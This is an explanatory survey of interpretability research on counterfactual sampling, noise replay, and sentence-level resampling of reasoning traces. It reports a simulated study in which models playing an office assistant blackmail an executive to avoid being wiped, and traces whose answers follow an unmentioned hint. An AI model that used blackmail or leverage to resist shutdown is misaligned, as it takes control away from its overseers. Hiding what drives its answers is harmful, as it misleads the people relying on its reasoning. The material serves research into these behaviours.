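Chatzi and colleagues tried replay on two models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. Llama wrote a short story about Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure and loses everyone she loves. They renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh noise, the story departed from the original after a few words. With replayed noise, it matched the original for about two more sentences, then diverged and ended with Maeve reunited with a lost love. Deleting "trusty" from the description of her ship changed only the story's last few words. These are single stories, so they don't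 establish how much a captain's name affects a story in general.

A larger test used 2,000 questions that people had asked chatbots. The researchers replaced one random token in each answer, in two different places, and regenerated the text after it. The new text stayed closer to the original when they reused the original random draws than when they used fresh ones, for both models and across the sampling settings they tried.

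Their other experiment separates the effect a change has through the text that follows it from the effect it has when that text is held fixed. They had the models invent census records that list sex early and income late, with marital status, occupation and other details in between. They then switched a person's sex and regenerated the income, either keeping the details in between or letting the model rewrite them. Among Llama's 114 usable records, the median income was the same for men and women, but replaying the random draws still showed a moderate effect. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they were switched to women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they were switched to men. The effect varied more from person to person when the model could rewrite the details.

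Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model instead of the text, to test whether supposedly precise edits leave unrelated text unchanged. One method, MEMIT, alters MLP weights to change a single fact. They used it to make GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, place the Louvre in Rome. They also tested steering, which shifts a model's activations while it runs, and instruction tuning, which trains a model further to follow requests. For each edit, they had the original model continue 500 openings of Wikipedia sentences, inferred the sampling noise behind each continuation, and replayed it through the edited model.

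A perfectly targeted edit would have left nearly all of these sentences unchanged. MEMIT came closest, with an edit distance of 10–15% between the original and replayed text. But it is hard to tell from edit distance how serious a side effect is, because one changed token early in a sentence can alter everything after it. A slight shift in probabilities may therefore score as badly as a broad one.

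MEMIT was meant to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome, but of 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris, only 54.6% placed it in Rome after replay. Some of those also changed in ways the edit did not intend. In one sentence, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the founding date from 1308 to 1108.

### Other samplers fit the same probabilities

All of these results depend on the rule that turns noise into tokens, and no amount of output can show which rule is right. In the plan example, a sampler could have the same probabilities but use a rule under which the draws that give plan A with the feature off are exactly those that give plan B with it on. Without the feature, a run that wrote plan A would then never have written it, and its chance of "yes" would be 0.10. The data are compatible with any figure from 0.10 to 0.30, and assuming stability gives 0.30.

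A more ordinary sampler lines the tokens up along the interval from 0 to 1, gives each a stretch as long as its probability, and picks the token whose stretch contains a single random number. Oberst and Sontag show that with four options, swapping the last two can change the counterfactual outcome without changing any probability. When Chatzi and colleagues tried this sampler, replaying the random numbers still kept the text closer to the original than drawing new ones did, but not as close as replaying Gumbel noise did. So how closely a counterfactual text resembles the original depends partly on the choice of sampler.

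Ravfogel and colleagues defend their use of Gumbel noise with a result from decision theory. The result concerns a scheme that adds independent noise from one distribution to each option's fixed score and picks the option with the largest sum. With more than two options, only Gumbel noise makes this scheme reproduce softmax probabilities. This rules out other noise within the scheme but doesn't justify the scheme itself, which they defend mainly by appeal to precedent and simplicity.

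Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, rejects replaying the random draws as a general account of counterfactuals. In his view, a language model is meant to be random, and the details of the random number generator are not part of the model. If the generator were seeded from the clock, what a model "would have written" could depend on the day. He proves that, on his account, one output carries no information about what a different prompt would have produced, so the right procedure is to run the new prompt with fresh random draws. His proof covers changes to the prompt, but the same reasoning applied to the feature would give 0.26.

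Beckers accepts that a bias towards the original text is sometimes useful, but objects that Gumbel noise adds more than stability requires. In one of his examples, three outcomes have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the second occurs. A change then moves the probabilities to 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Either remaining outcome is consistent with stability, so stability is no reason to depart from 0.4 and 0.6, yet Gumbel-max replay gives probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65.

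The objection seems weaker when the software samples with Gumbel noise and records it. Replaying that noise then correctly shows what the program would have output, whatever one thinks of counterfactuals in general. When the sampler is unknown, the noise has to be inferred by assuming a sampling process that may not have produced the text.

### When the same token means something else

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, raise a different problem. Replay makes the originally sampled token more likely in the new situation, even if the token's meaning has changed. In their example, a model playing an adventure game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the lion. Replay makes option 2 more likely there, although the model's first choice was cautious.

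They propose inferring noise for a category of action, such as cautious or bold, instead of for the token. They work out which category the model would have chosen in the new situation, then sample actions and weight each one by how well it fits that category. This requires only samples from the model, not its logits.

They repeated the gender-steering experiment on 250 short biographies generated by GPT2-XL. The most likely profession differed from the original in 40% of cases with token-level replay and 4% with categories. In a test on Reddit comments with the same model, the most likely emotion changed in 32% of cases with token-level replay and 2% with categories. When another language model chose the categories, the gap narrowed to 54% with token-level replay against 27% with categories.

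The category method favours the original category much as replay favours the original token, so its low rate of change is expected and doesn't show that the method is more accurate. Whether a low rate is desirable depends on the question. If steering alters an early word and the profession changes as a result, that is a real effect on the program's output, and Ravfogel and colleagues were looking for such effects.

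Categories do suit reasoning better in one respect. A model can word plan A in thousands of ways, and the figure of 0.25 holds only if one token decides between the plans. If the plans themselves were the categories, the same calculation would work whatever the wording.

### Reasoning traces

Chatzi and colleagues suggest using replay to measure how much each part of a response matters to its conclusion, which would be useful for reasoning traces. A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that does this, though one may exist. The newest application found, *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026), revises school and university writing. It infers noise from a student's essay as if a language model had written it, then replays that noise with a prompt that asks for a different score. The revised essay still resembles the student's own, and a multiplier on the noise controls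 how closely. The dispute over counterfactuals does not affect this use, because it requires only a similar essay, not a true account of what the student would have written.

The main obstacle to replaying reasoning traces is probably their length. The software reuses the noise position by position, so if the new text becomes one token longer than the original, all the later noise is applied to the wrong words. After that, replay is likely to behave much like fresh sampling. In a trace of several thousand tokens, replay could identify the first word that a change would have altered, but it might reveal little more about the final answer than a new sample would.

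## Thought Anchors: measuring a sentence by resampling from it

Sampling with fresh noise works on traces of any length, as long as the question is about the model's tendencies and not about one particular run. Researchers cut a trace at some point, let the model continue from there many times, and count the answers. Each complete continuation is a rollout, and drawing many rollouts from one point is resampling. Every rollout ends in an answer, so rollouts can be compared even if they differ in wording and length. Some will also follow a plan that isn't in the original transcript, which shows what happens after that plan.

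Bogdan and colleagues resample from every sentence of a reasoning trace. They call sentences with an outsized influence on what follows "thought anchors".

### Forced answers and forking tokens

An older test interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately. The researcher cuts the trace after some sentence, appends words such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and records what the model writes next. If the answers change when the cut moves one sentence later, the researcher attributes the change to the added sentence. Each trial takes only a few tokens, so the test needs much less compute than resampling. But it measures what the model can answer at that point, which may differ from the answer the trace would eventually reach.

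Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, let the model finish instead, and did so at every token. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write one response by always taking the most likely token. At each position they then listed the tokens that had at least a 5% chance of coming next and drew 30 completions after each one. If o(t, w) is the distribution of final answers when token w comes at position t, the distribution for the position as a whole is

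o(t) = Σ p(w | text before t) · o(t, w)

with the sum over the listed tokens. Plotting o(t) along the response shows where the answer gets settled.

In one example, the question depends on identifying an actress born on 19 June 1972. The right answer, Robin Tunney, stayed the most likely one for the first 33 tokens. Then the model wrote that the actress was Mia Sara, who was born in a different year, and nearly all completions from that point answered "Mia Sara". If the next token had been "Robin" instead, most would have answered "Robin Tunney". Other branch points looked trivial, as in a maths problem where the most likely answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by". A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of the puzzles about joining the last letters of names and 43% of the multiple-choice knowledge questions, but in none of the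 coin-flip puzzles.

This took about a million tokens per response, even though the responses were fairly short, and Bigelow and colleagues limited themselves to 30 questions per task. A reasoning trace of several thousand tokens would require far more, which is one reason to work with larger units. Bogdan and Macar, in a post about their paper, say that there are 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens and that a sentence often puts forward a single proposition. Paragraphs would require even less resampling but are more likely to combine several steps. Sentences also make it easier to judge whether a replacement differs in meaning from the original, which is hard to do with a single token.

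Earlier work had also resampled by sentence. *Measuring beliefs of language models during chain of thought* describes an experiment in which small Qwen1.5 models answered simple maths questions. The models generated ten continuations from the end of each sentence, and the measure was how many reached the original answer.

### Three measures of importance

In the first version of their paper, from June 2025, Bogdan and colleagues used ten problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each. (A revision that October raised the number of problems to 20.) To find problems that the model solved only some of the time, they ran it ten times on each of 1,000 candidates. On a problem that the model always solves, hardly any sentence could shift the answers, however much it contributed to the solution. They also left out sentences that came after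 the point where more than 98% of rollouts agreed on the answer.

Call the sentences of a trace S₁, S₂ and so on. Let Fᵢ be the distribution of answers when the model has to answer immediately after Sᵢ, estimated from 100 trials. The forced-answer importance of Sᵢ is the KL divergence

D(Fᵢ₋₁ ‖ Fᵢ)

Let Rᵢ be the distribution of final answers over 100 rollouts that start after Sᵢ. The resampling importance of Sᵢ is

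D(Rᵢ₋₁ ‖ Rᵢ)

The rollouts behind Rᵢ₋₁ start just before Sᵢ, so each begins with a replacement sentence Tᵢ. The replacements are on-policy, meaning that they are sampled from the model as usual, not edited in from text it would never produce. The rollouts that start after one sentence are also used as the ones that start before the next.

However, the model often writes nearly the same sentence again. Those rollouts show little about what would happen without Sᵢ, so Bogdan and colleagues drop them. They pass both sentences through an embedding model (all-MiniLM-L6-v2), which turns each one into a list of 384 numbers, and compute the cosine similarity

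cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. They count Tᵢ as different in meaning if the similarity is below 0.8, the median over all pairs of original and replacement in their data. The counterfactual importance of Sᵢ is then

D(Rᵢ₋₁ given that Tᵢ differs from Sᵢ ‖ Rᵢ)

The filter can greatly change the measured importance. Suppose the model gets the right answer 90% of the time after Sᵢ or a similar sentence and 10% of the time after a different one, and that it writes something like Sᵢ in 80% of rollouts. Without the filter, the accuracy before Sᵢ is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, and the resampling importance is only 0.10. With the filter, the comparison is between 10% and 90%, and the counterfactual importance is 1.76.

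Bogdan and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered measure may overestimate the importance of sentences that keep recurring in similar form. In this example it underestimates one, as it will whenever similar sentences lead to similar answers, because they bring the first distribution closer to the second. Apart from sampling noise, the unfiltered score can exceed the filtered one only if similar sentences lead to different answers, which may well happen with calculations. The line "6×65536=393216" and the same line with a wrong product would probably have nearly identical embeddings, so the filter would discard the replacement that matters most.

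### Plans score high and calculations low

Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort the sentences into eight types. These examples all come from a trace about a base-16 number, except the last.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Problem setup | "Okay, so I have this problem where I need to find out…" |
| Plan generation | "Let's try that approach to cross-verify." |
| Fact retrieval | "Each digit represents a power of 16." |
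| Active computation | "So, 6×65536=393216" |
| Uncertainty management | "Wait, is that always the case?" |
| Result consolidation | "That's five digits in total." |
| Self checking | "Wait, let me check my calculations again." |
| Final answer emission | "Therefore, the answer is…" |

Active computation is the most common sentence type (33%), followed by fact retrieval (20%), plan generation (16%) and uncertainty management (14%), which includes backtracking.

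Computations have the highest forced-answer importance, but plan generation and uncertainty management have higher counterfactual importance than computation and fact retrieval. Self checking scores fairly low, and sentences that state the final answer score lowest. Plan generation and uncertainty management also ranked above computation and fact retrieval for a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same questions.

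The two measures disagree because they assign credit at different points in the reasoning. Suppose a model writes a good plan and then carries out the calculation. If forced to answer just before or just after the plan, it would be right 10% of the time, because it hasn't calculated anything yet. If forced to answer after the calculation, it would be right 95% of the time. Among full rollouts, accuracy might be 30% before the plan, 90% after it and 95% after the calculation. The forced-answer scores are then 0 for the plan and 2.38 for the calculation, while the resampling scores are 1.03 and 0.02.

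So a low counterfactual score for a calculation means that by the time the model got there, it was going to do the calculation anyway, or something that led to the same answers. The model may still have needed the calculation. The replacements fit this reading. Plan and uncertainty sentences were often replaced by sentences with a different meaning, whereas the replacements for calculations tended to be much like the originals.

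The comparison of sentence types also depends on GPT-4o's labels, and some types are hard to tell apart. In the base-16 trace, "Let me check that." is labelled uncertainty management, while "Wait, let me check my calculations again." is labelled self checking. Uncertainty management scores high and self checking scores low, and a different labelling might change the size of that gap.

It is also unclear how far the pattern extends beyond maths. *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, a small project on legal reasoning, found that most of the important sentences retrieved facts. This seems plausible, since the answer to a legal question may depend on which fact of the case the model brings up, and there may be less calculation for a plan to organise.

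### The base-16 problem

One of the ten problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The right answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the obvious answer is 5 × 4 = 20, but 6 is 0110 in binary, and the zero at the front of the number doesn't count.

The trace that Bogdan and colleagues follow starts with the obvious approach, counting five digits at sentences 6 and 7 (numbered from 0), multiplying by four at sentence 8 and settling on 20 at sentence 11. The share of rollouts that end in the right answer falls steadily over these sentences. Sentence 12 expresses doubt and proposes converting the number or checking for a leading zero. The share of correct rollouts then rises sharply at sentence 13, which begins "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value of 66666₁₆ in decimal" and has the highest counterfactual importance in the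 trace.

The model then calculates that the number is 419,430 in decimal. This is between 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and 2¹⁹ = 524,288, so the number has 19 binary digits, as the model writes in sentence 41.

Forcing an answer after sentence 13 does not show that the reasoning changes course there, because the only answer in the text so far is 20 and the model has not begun the conversion that will contradict it. A person reading the trace might well miss the change too. Accuracy was still falling at sentence 12, although that sentence looks more important because it starts with "But wait" and mentions the leading zero that makes the problem difficult. The doubt could have led the model to recheck the digits one by one, which tends to give 20 again.

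Bogdan and colleagues print five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. Three led to wrong answers. One gives the first digit as 6, "which in binary is 0110", another is a plan to convert the first few digits to binary, and the third is only a plan to think about the conversion. The two that led to the right answer are plans to convert the number to decimal first and to convert it step by step. Bogdan and Macar write that sentence 13 determines the contents of all the sentences after it. This seems too strong, because the model had other ways to reach 19 from the same point and still expressed doubt about the result long after sentence 41. The rollouts agreed completely only after sentence 73.

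### From one sentence to another

Resampling can also measure the effect of a sentence on a later sentence. To score the influence of Sᵢ on a later sentence Sⱼ, Bogdan and colleagues look for Sⱼ in the rollouts that keep Sᵢ and in those that replace it:

importance(Sᵢ → Sⱼ) = P(Sⱼ appears | Sᵢ kept) − P(Sⱼ appears | Sᵢ replaced by a different sentence)

A sentence "appears" in a rollout if its closest match there has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The score is positive if Sᵢ makes Sⱼ more likely and negative if it makes Sⱼ less likely.

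"Thought Anchors" illustrates this with a question about how many more 4s than 8s are needed to print the page numbers of a 488-page book. A sentence in which the model plans to count the 4s in the units place raises the chance of the later sentence "Starting with the 4's." by 0.39. A sentence in which it adds up the 4s and gets 187 lowers the chance of a late recheck of the 4s in the hundreds place by 0.22. When the recheck occurs, it raises the chance of the sentence stating the final answer by 0.41.

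The trace arrives at a difference of 89 instead of 90 because it counts 48 fours in the units place, where there are 49. The late recheck covered the hundreds place, which was already right. The scores therefore show what led the model to finish the problem, but they would not have helped anyone find the mistake. They might even hide a mistake, because a sentence with a different number can still count as a match.

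These scores are total effects, and Bogdan and colleagues use their attention methods to isolate the direct ones.

### What it costs

A trace of 144 sentences with 100 rollouts per sentence requires 14,400 rollouts. A rollout from the start of the trace regenerates about 4,200 tokens and one from the end almost none, so the average is about 2,100. The total is about 30 million tokens for one trace and 600 million for all 20. Stopping once the answer has settled saves some of these tokens. One trace would cost about $60 at the GPT-3.5 price in *Forking Paths*, $2 per million tokens, although a 14-billion-parameter model should be cheaper to run. Drawing 100 rollouts at every token would take nearly 900 million tokens per trace.

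Estimates from 100 rollouts are still noisy. When the true accuracy is 50%, the standard error is 5 points for each estimate and 7 points for the difference between two neighbouring sentences. If no sentence in a 144-sentence trace had any effect, about seven would still show a change of 14 points or more by chance. The jump at sentence 13 is too large to be noise, but small bumps in such a curve mean little. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts.

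The filter adds to the problem by leaving fewer rollouts to compare. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the scores become unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ from the original. KL divergence can't be negative, so noise also pushes the scores up. With two possible answers and all 100 rollouts on each side, a sentence with no effect would score about 0.01 on average. With ten left on one side, it would score about 0.055, as much as a real shift from 50% to 66%. Calculations have the fewest usable replacements, so this bias should inflate their scores more than those of plans, and it can't explain why calculations score low.

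In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) examined whether fewer rollouts are enough. With 1,000 samples at every token, the curve of answers became smooth apart from a few sudden jumps, so most of the unevenness in curves based on fewer samples comes from sampling. Their method finds the jumps with a change-point algorithm and, between jumps, pools the counts from neighbouring positions. They tested it sentence by sentence on R1-Distill-Llama-8B with multiple-choice questions. Smoothing had the same effect as taking 4.9 times as many rollouts when there were 5 per sentence, and 3.1 times as many when there were 30. At 100 per sentence, the number Bogdan and colleagues used, it was equivalent to only 1.1 times as many.

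With limited compute, 30 rollouts or fewer can give a decent overall curve, but finding the important sentences is harder. Bigelow and colleagues found that smoothing did slightly worse than the raw counts around the largest jumps. Resampling only every few sentences also makes it harder to see where the answer changes.

### Redundant steps and the similarity threshold

Bogdan and colleagues call their work preliminary and name overdetermination as one of its limits. Suppose two sentences in a trace would each be enough to lead the model to the right answer. Replacing either one changes nothing, because the other is still there or the model will still write it, so both score zero and appear not to matter. *Thought Branches* (2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, takes up the related case in which the content of a removed sentence returns later in the trace, and measures how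 often one has to remove it.

"Thought Anchors" also does not formally examine error correction. If a model makes a calculation error but catches it in 95% of rollouts, the sentence containing the error will score close to zero. In one of the other 5%, that error may be the reason the answer is wrong. Counterfactual importance averages over what the model tends to do after a sentence, so it can differ greatly from the sentence's effect in the run that someone wants to explain.

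The choice of 0.8 as the threshold also affects every counterfactual score. Because 0.8 is the median similarity, about half of all replacements count as different, whether or not half of them really are. Another model or subject would have a different median, which makes scores from different studies hard to compare. Similarity also depends on how the embedding model represents wording, and the same plan can be worded in many ways. In the base-16 problem, one replacement for sentence 13, "Let me try converting the number to decimal first", states the same plan in fewer words. The filter drops this replacement if its similarity to sentence 13 is 0.81, but counts it as an alternative to the plan if the similarity is 0.79. In the second case, the replacement lowers the score of sentence 13 because it led to the right answer.

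## Thought Branches: sentences whose content returns after removal

A sentence can score close to zero on counterfactual importance because the model soon writes the same idea again after the sentence is removed. Uzay Macar, Paul Bogdan, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda developed a way to deal with this in *Thought Branches*, released in October 2025 and published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

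*Thought Branches* argues that a single trace can't show what caused a model's decision. A reader may see the model state a reason and then act on it, but to know whether it would have acted the same way without the reason, the reader would need traces that the model didn't write. The slides for the paper compare a chain of thought to the activations in a forward pass, since both are series of intermediate results in which one can intervene. The thesis is about causes that act through the text, since an attribution graph can find the causes of a single prediction in one trace.

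### Removing an idea until it stays away

Suppose someone asks a model to plan a hike over a mountain pass in March, and it writes this short (invented) trace:

1. The user wants to take the high route in March.
2. The pass is usually under snow until May.
3. So I should suggest the valley route.

Now delete everything after sentence 1 and let the model continue:

2. The high route is 14 km long.
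3. There is a hut halfway.
4. But the pass will still have snow on it in March.
5. So the valley route is better.

The deleted idea reappears two sentences later. If we cut the text again just before the new sentence 4, the model might write "They should bring enough water" and recommend the high route without mentioning snow.

Resilience measures how many times one has to remove the content of a sentence before it stays away. The software resamples from the position of the sentence and looks for the closest match in the new text, using the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings. If the similarity is above the median for the data, the software cuts the text at the match, resamples from there and adds one to the score. It stops when it finds no match or reaches a maximum number of rounds. (This counts returns, so the snow sentence scores 1. The paper also describes resilience as the number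 of interventions needed, which would be 2.)

Macar and colleagues use the rollouts in which the content has gone for good to compute a revised score, counterfactual++ importance:

D(Rᵢ₋₁ given that no sentence from position i onward resembles Sᵢ ‖ Rᵢ)

The ordinary score requires only the sentence at position i to be different.

The two scores can differ widely. Suppose the model recommends the valley in 95% of rollouts that mention snow and in 20% of those that don't, and that snow still comes up later 90% of the time when sentence 2 is about something else. After a different sentence 2, the model recommends the valley in 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 87.5% of rollouts, so the counterfactual importance of the snow sentence is only 0.04. Its counterfactual++ importance, which compares 20% with 95%, is 1.91.

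### What else is different when the idea never returns

Rollouts that never return to an idea may be unusual in other ways. In the hiking example, say 80% of the rollouts with a different sentence 2 go on to discuss conditions on the route and 20% discuss the user's fitness. Snow comes up in 95% of the rollouts about conditions and 70% of those about fitness, or 90% overall. Fitness is therefore the subject of 60% of the rollouts that never mention snow. If the model recommends the valley in 35% of the snow-free rollouts about conditions and 10% of those about fitness, the average is 20%, as before. But part of the drop from 95% to 20% now comes from the change of subject.

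Repeated cutting reduces this problem compared with discarding the rollouts that mention snow. If the software always cut at the first mention and kept the text before it, 80% of the rollouts would still be about conditions. The model would recommend the valley in 30% of all rollouts, and the score would be 1.50 instead of 1.91. But the published algorithm cuts at the closest match, so an earlier, looser mention can stay in the text, and the formula then excludes that rollout. It also excludes rollouts that still contain the idea after every round, so some of the selection remains.

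Cutting also produces texts that the model might almost never write as a whole, even though it wrote every sentence in them. If each of 20 later sentences has a 20% chance of mentioning snow, only about 1% of the model's continuations would never mention it. One check would be to remove something that shouldn't matter, such as the length of the route, the same number of times and see whether the answers change.

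A sentence's resilience score also depends on how much text follows it and how generic it is. An early sentence has more later sentences that might match it, and a generic sentence will have more near matches than a specific one.

When an idea is resilient, a researcher building an attribution graph has to decide which occurrence to trace. A graph for the word "snow" in the original sentence 2 might lead back to "March" and "high route" in the request. If a graph for the later mention leads back to the same words, they probably explain the recommendation better than anything specific to sentence 2. A researcher relying on a plain counterfactual score might have skipped both sentences.

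### Stated self-preservation and the decision to blackmail

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a simulated office scenario in which a model may resort to blackmail. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a consulting firm's email. It reads that Kyle, the new technology chief, is having an affair. It also reads that Kyle will wipe it in seven minutes, at 5 p.m., and that only he can stop the wipe. Its instructions are to consider what its situation implies for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals".

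The researchers used four open models (a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, Qwen3-235B, Llama Nemotron Ultra and DeepSeek R1-0528). For each model, they took 20 traces that led to blackmail and drew 100 rollouts per sentence. Resampling from inside a trace requires the raw text, but many newer closed models show only a summary of their reasoning, as *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* points out. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and labelled the sentences by type.

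Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models, at roughly one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was between about 0.001 and 0.003. The ordinary counterfactual score was similar for every type of sentence, but sentences that form a plan stood out on counterfactual++. Inserting extra statements about self-preservation also barely changed the rate of blackmail.

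When two outcomes are about equally likely, a score of 0.003 corresponds to a shift of about 4 percentage points. That score is lower than the roughly 0.01 that noise alone would produce with 100 rollouts on each side. It may be so low because the outcome hardly varied in many of the traces, since all of them came from runs that ended in blackmail. The difference between plans and statements about survival is therefore more informative than the absolute scores.

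Macar and colleagues suggest that the model states these reasons after the fact and that they do not drive the decision. They call this a null finding and don't consider it definitive, because they studied only the text, not the model's internals. The experiment removes the sentence about survival, but the emails about the wipe stay in the prompt, where attention heads can access them at every later position. Those emails could trigger a motive that shapes the plan without the model stating it.

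A graph for a word in "My primary goal is survival" would therefore explain a sentence that seems to have little effect on the decision. It would be more useful to graph a word in the sentence where the model plans to threaten Kyle. A strong path to that word from the emails about the wipe would be evidence for a motive that resampling had not detected.

### Replacements that the model could have written

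Many researchers have tested chains of thought by writing sentences into them. Macar and colleagues call an edit off-policy if the model would not plausibly have produced the new sentence at that point. They make on-policy edits by having the model generate a batch of candidate sentences from the text so far and using embeddings to select those with the desired meaning.

Thought Branches compared on-policy and off-policy sentences in the blackmail scenario and in a similar one about whistleblowing. The inserted sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, proposed a pause or otherwise encouraged the model to reconsider. The off-policy sentences, which were handwritten or taken from other models' traces or the same model's traces in other contexts, mostly changed the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing very little. On-policy sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and for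 some targets they eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar whether the researchers intervened at the five most important positions in each trace or at random ones.

*Thought Branches* also reports how the model reacted in the 128 characters after each insertion. The table leaves out a third reaction, in which the model acknowledged the inserted sentence but kept to its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed | Maths: no effect | Maths: plan changed |
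|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| On-policy | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, on-policy sentences changed the plan only slightly more often than handwritten ones. That small difference cannot explain their much larger effect on the final decision, which may come from changes that last. In maths problems, the model ignored handwritten sentences least often and on-policy ones most often. Macar and colleagues suggest that in maths, corrections depend less on context.

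The same words have the same effect whoever wrote them, so the difference must come from the words themselves and how well they fit. In one example, the researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this." after a sentence about Kyle's passcode, and the model went on to discuss his keycard. In another, the model had raised the possibility that Kyle's lover had the passcode. The on-policy replacement was "However, that's speculative," and the model then considered emailing the board. The on-policy sentence responds to a particular idea, which may explain some of its advantage.

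Macar and colleagues think that off-policy text triggers error correction, so the model ignores or overwrites the text. Their slides give two possible reasons, labeled "not me" and "not relevant". Later studies make it unlikely that models usually notice the tampering. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the traces they gave to four open models and asked the models whether their reasoning had changed. Accuracy was generally only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. On two of the three question sets, most results were no better than chance even when the second half of the trace was missing.

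A model can also move away from an edit without recognising that it didn't write it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted reasoning that argued against a model's usual preference on questions such as whether it would choose indie or blockbuster games. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, moved away from the inserted position in 49% of cases. In about half of those, it still attributed the text to itself when asked. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models flagged the text, while a conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. This suggests that edits understate effects partly because the rest of the context still supports the original conclusion.

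Edits can have large effects too. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) describes a robot controller that writes out its reasoning before it acts. When the instruction was corrupted, replacing the controller's reasoning with a correct version recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate. Corrupting the reasoning under a correct instruction lowered the success rate by 20.8 points. These edits only swapped one named thing for another, so the text remained fluent, and the controller may have had little opportunity to revise its reasoning.

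A hand edit that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the original sentence doesn't matter, and a poor reason not to trace it. An attribution graph of the edited text may also be misleading, because it might mostly contain features that help the model overrule the edit, and those features may have had no part in the original answer.

### Transplanting a hinted trace

Some influences act through many sentences at once. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice exam questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They found 40 problems in which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points. For each problem, they chose a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. In a method they call transplant resampling, they copied the first sentence of the trace into a prompt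 with the same question but no hint, and drew 100 rollouts. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end of the trace.

Attention heads can't read a hint that isn't in the prompt, so the method isolates the influence that comes through the copied sentences. It doesn't show what share of the hint's usual influence comes through them, because the researchers selected traces in which the model had followed the hint.

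The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually over the trace. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, an earlier post on the experiment, describes a 30-sentence trace in which copying the first eight sentences raises the share from 10% to 30%. The post suggests that a hint might raise the chance of a supporting sentence from 5% to 10%, and that many such nudges add up. Hinted traces contained the word "Wait" 30% less often, so the hint seems to make the model less likely to revisit its reasoning. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's hinted arithmetic problem, by contrast, much of the influence came through a single written digit.

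Resampling has trouble finding the source of a gradual rise. According to *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, a personal write-up that reanalyses 28 of the problems, the share of hinted answers rises from 30% when none of the trace is copied to 99% when all of it is. Over 30 sentences, that averages a little more than 2 percentage points per sentence, which is well within the sampling error of 100 rollouts, so most of the individual increases would be undetectable even though the total is large.

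The gradual rise may not be specific to hints, either. Each copied sentence gives the model more information about where the trace is heading, and the last ones may state the answer. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) cites earlier work in which models became steadily more committed to an answer as the copied text got longer. In a control from the write-up on transfer across model families, smaller models continued either hinted traces or correct traces that the 14-billion-parameter model had written without a hint. For R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the hinted traces raised the share of hinted answers from 30% to 93%, and the correct traces raised the share of correct answers from 33% to 91%. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 30% to 77% and 36% to 84%. The hinted traces do pass on their bias through the text, but correct traces pass on their conclusions about as strongly. The write-up also reports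 that the original list of 47 problems contained only 38 different questions.

When an influence is this diffuse, researchers can pool similar sentences from many traces. Macar and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, which had to decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job. They changed only the name on each of eight résumés to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. For each combination, they generated 500 traces, resampled once from every sentence, and grouped the sentences by meaning. For one résumé, sentences like "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the share of yes decisions by 7.5 percentage points. For another, sentences noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points. In a separate regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap between decisions on Black women and White men.

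The sentence groups are rough. Macar and colleagues write that calling a candidate overqualified tends to lead to a no, but the sentence "So maybe he's overqualified." raised the share of yes decisions by about one percentage point for four of the eight résumés. Pooling sentences can still suggest what kind of choice to trace. In the hint experiment, a good place to trace is just after a doubtful claim in favour of the hinted answer, where the model might otherwise write "Wait". An attribution graph built there, with the hint still in the prompt, could show whether the hint lowers the logit for that word. Accounting for much of the hint's effect would take several such graphs from different traces.

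## Receiver heads and attention suppression: importance read from attention

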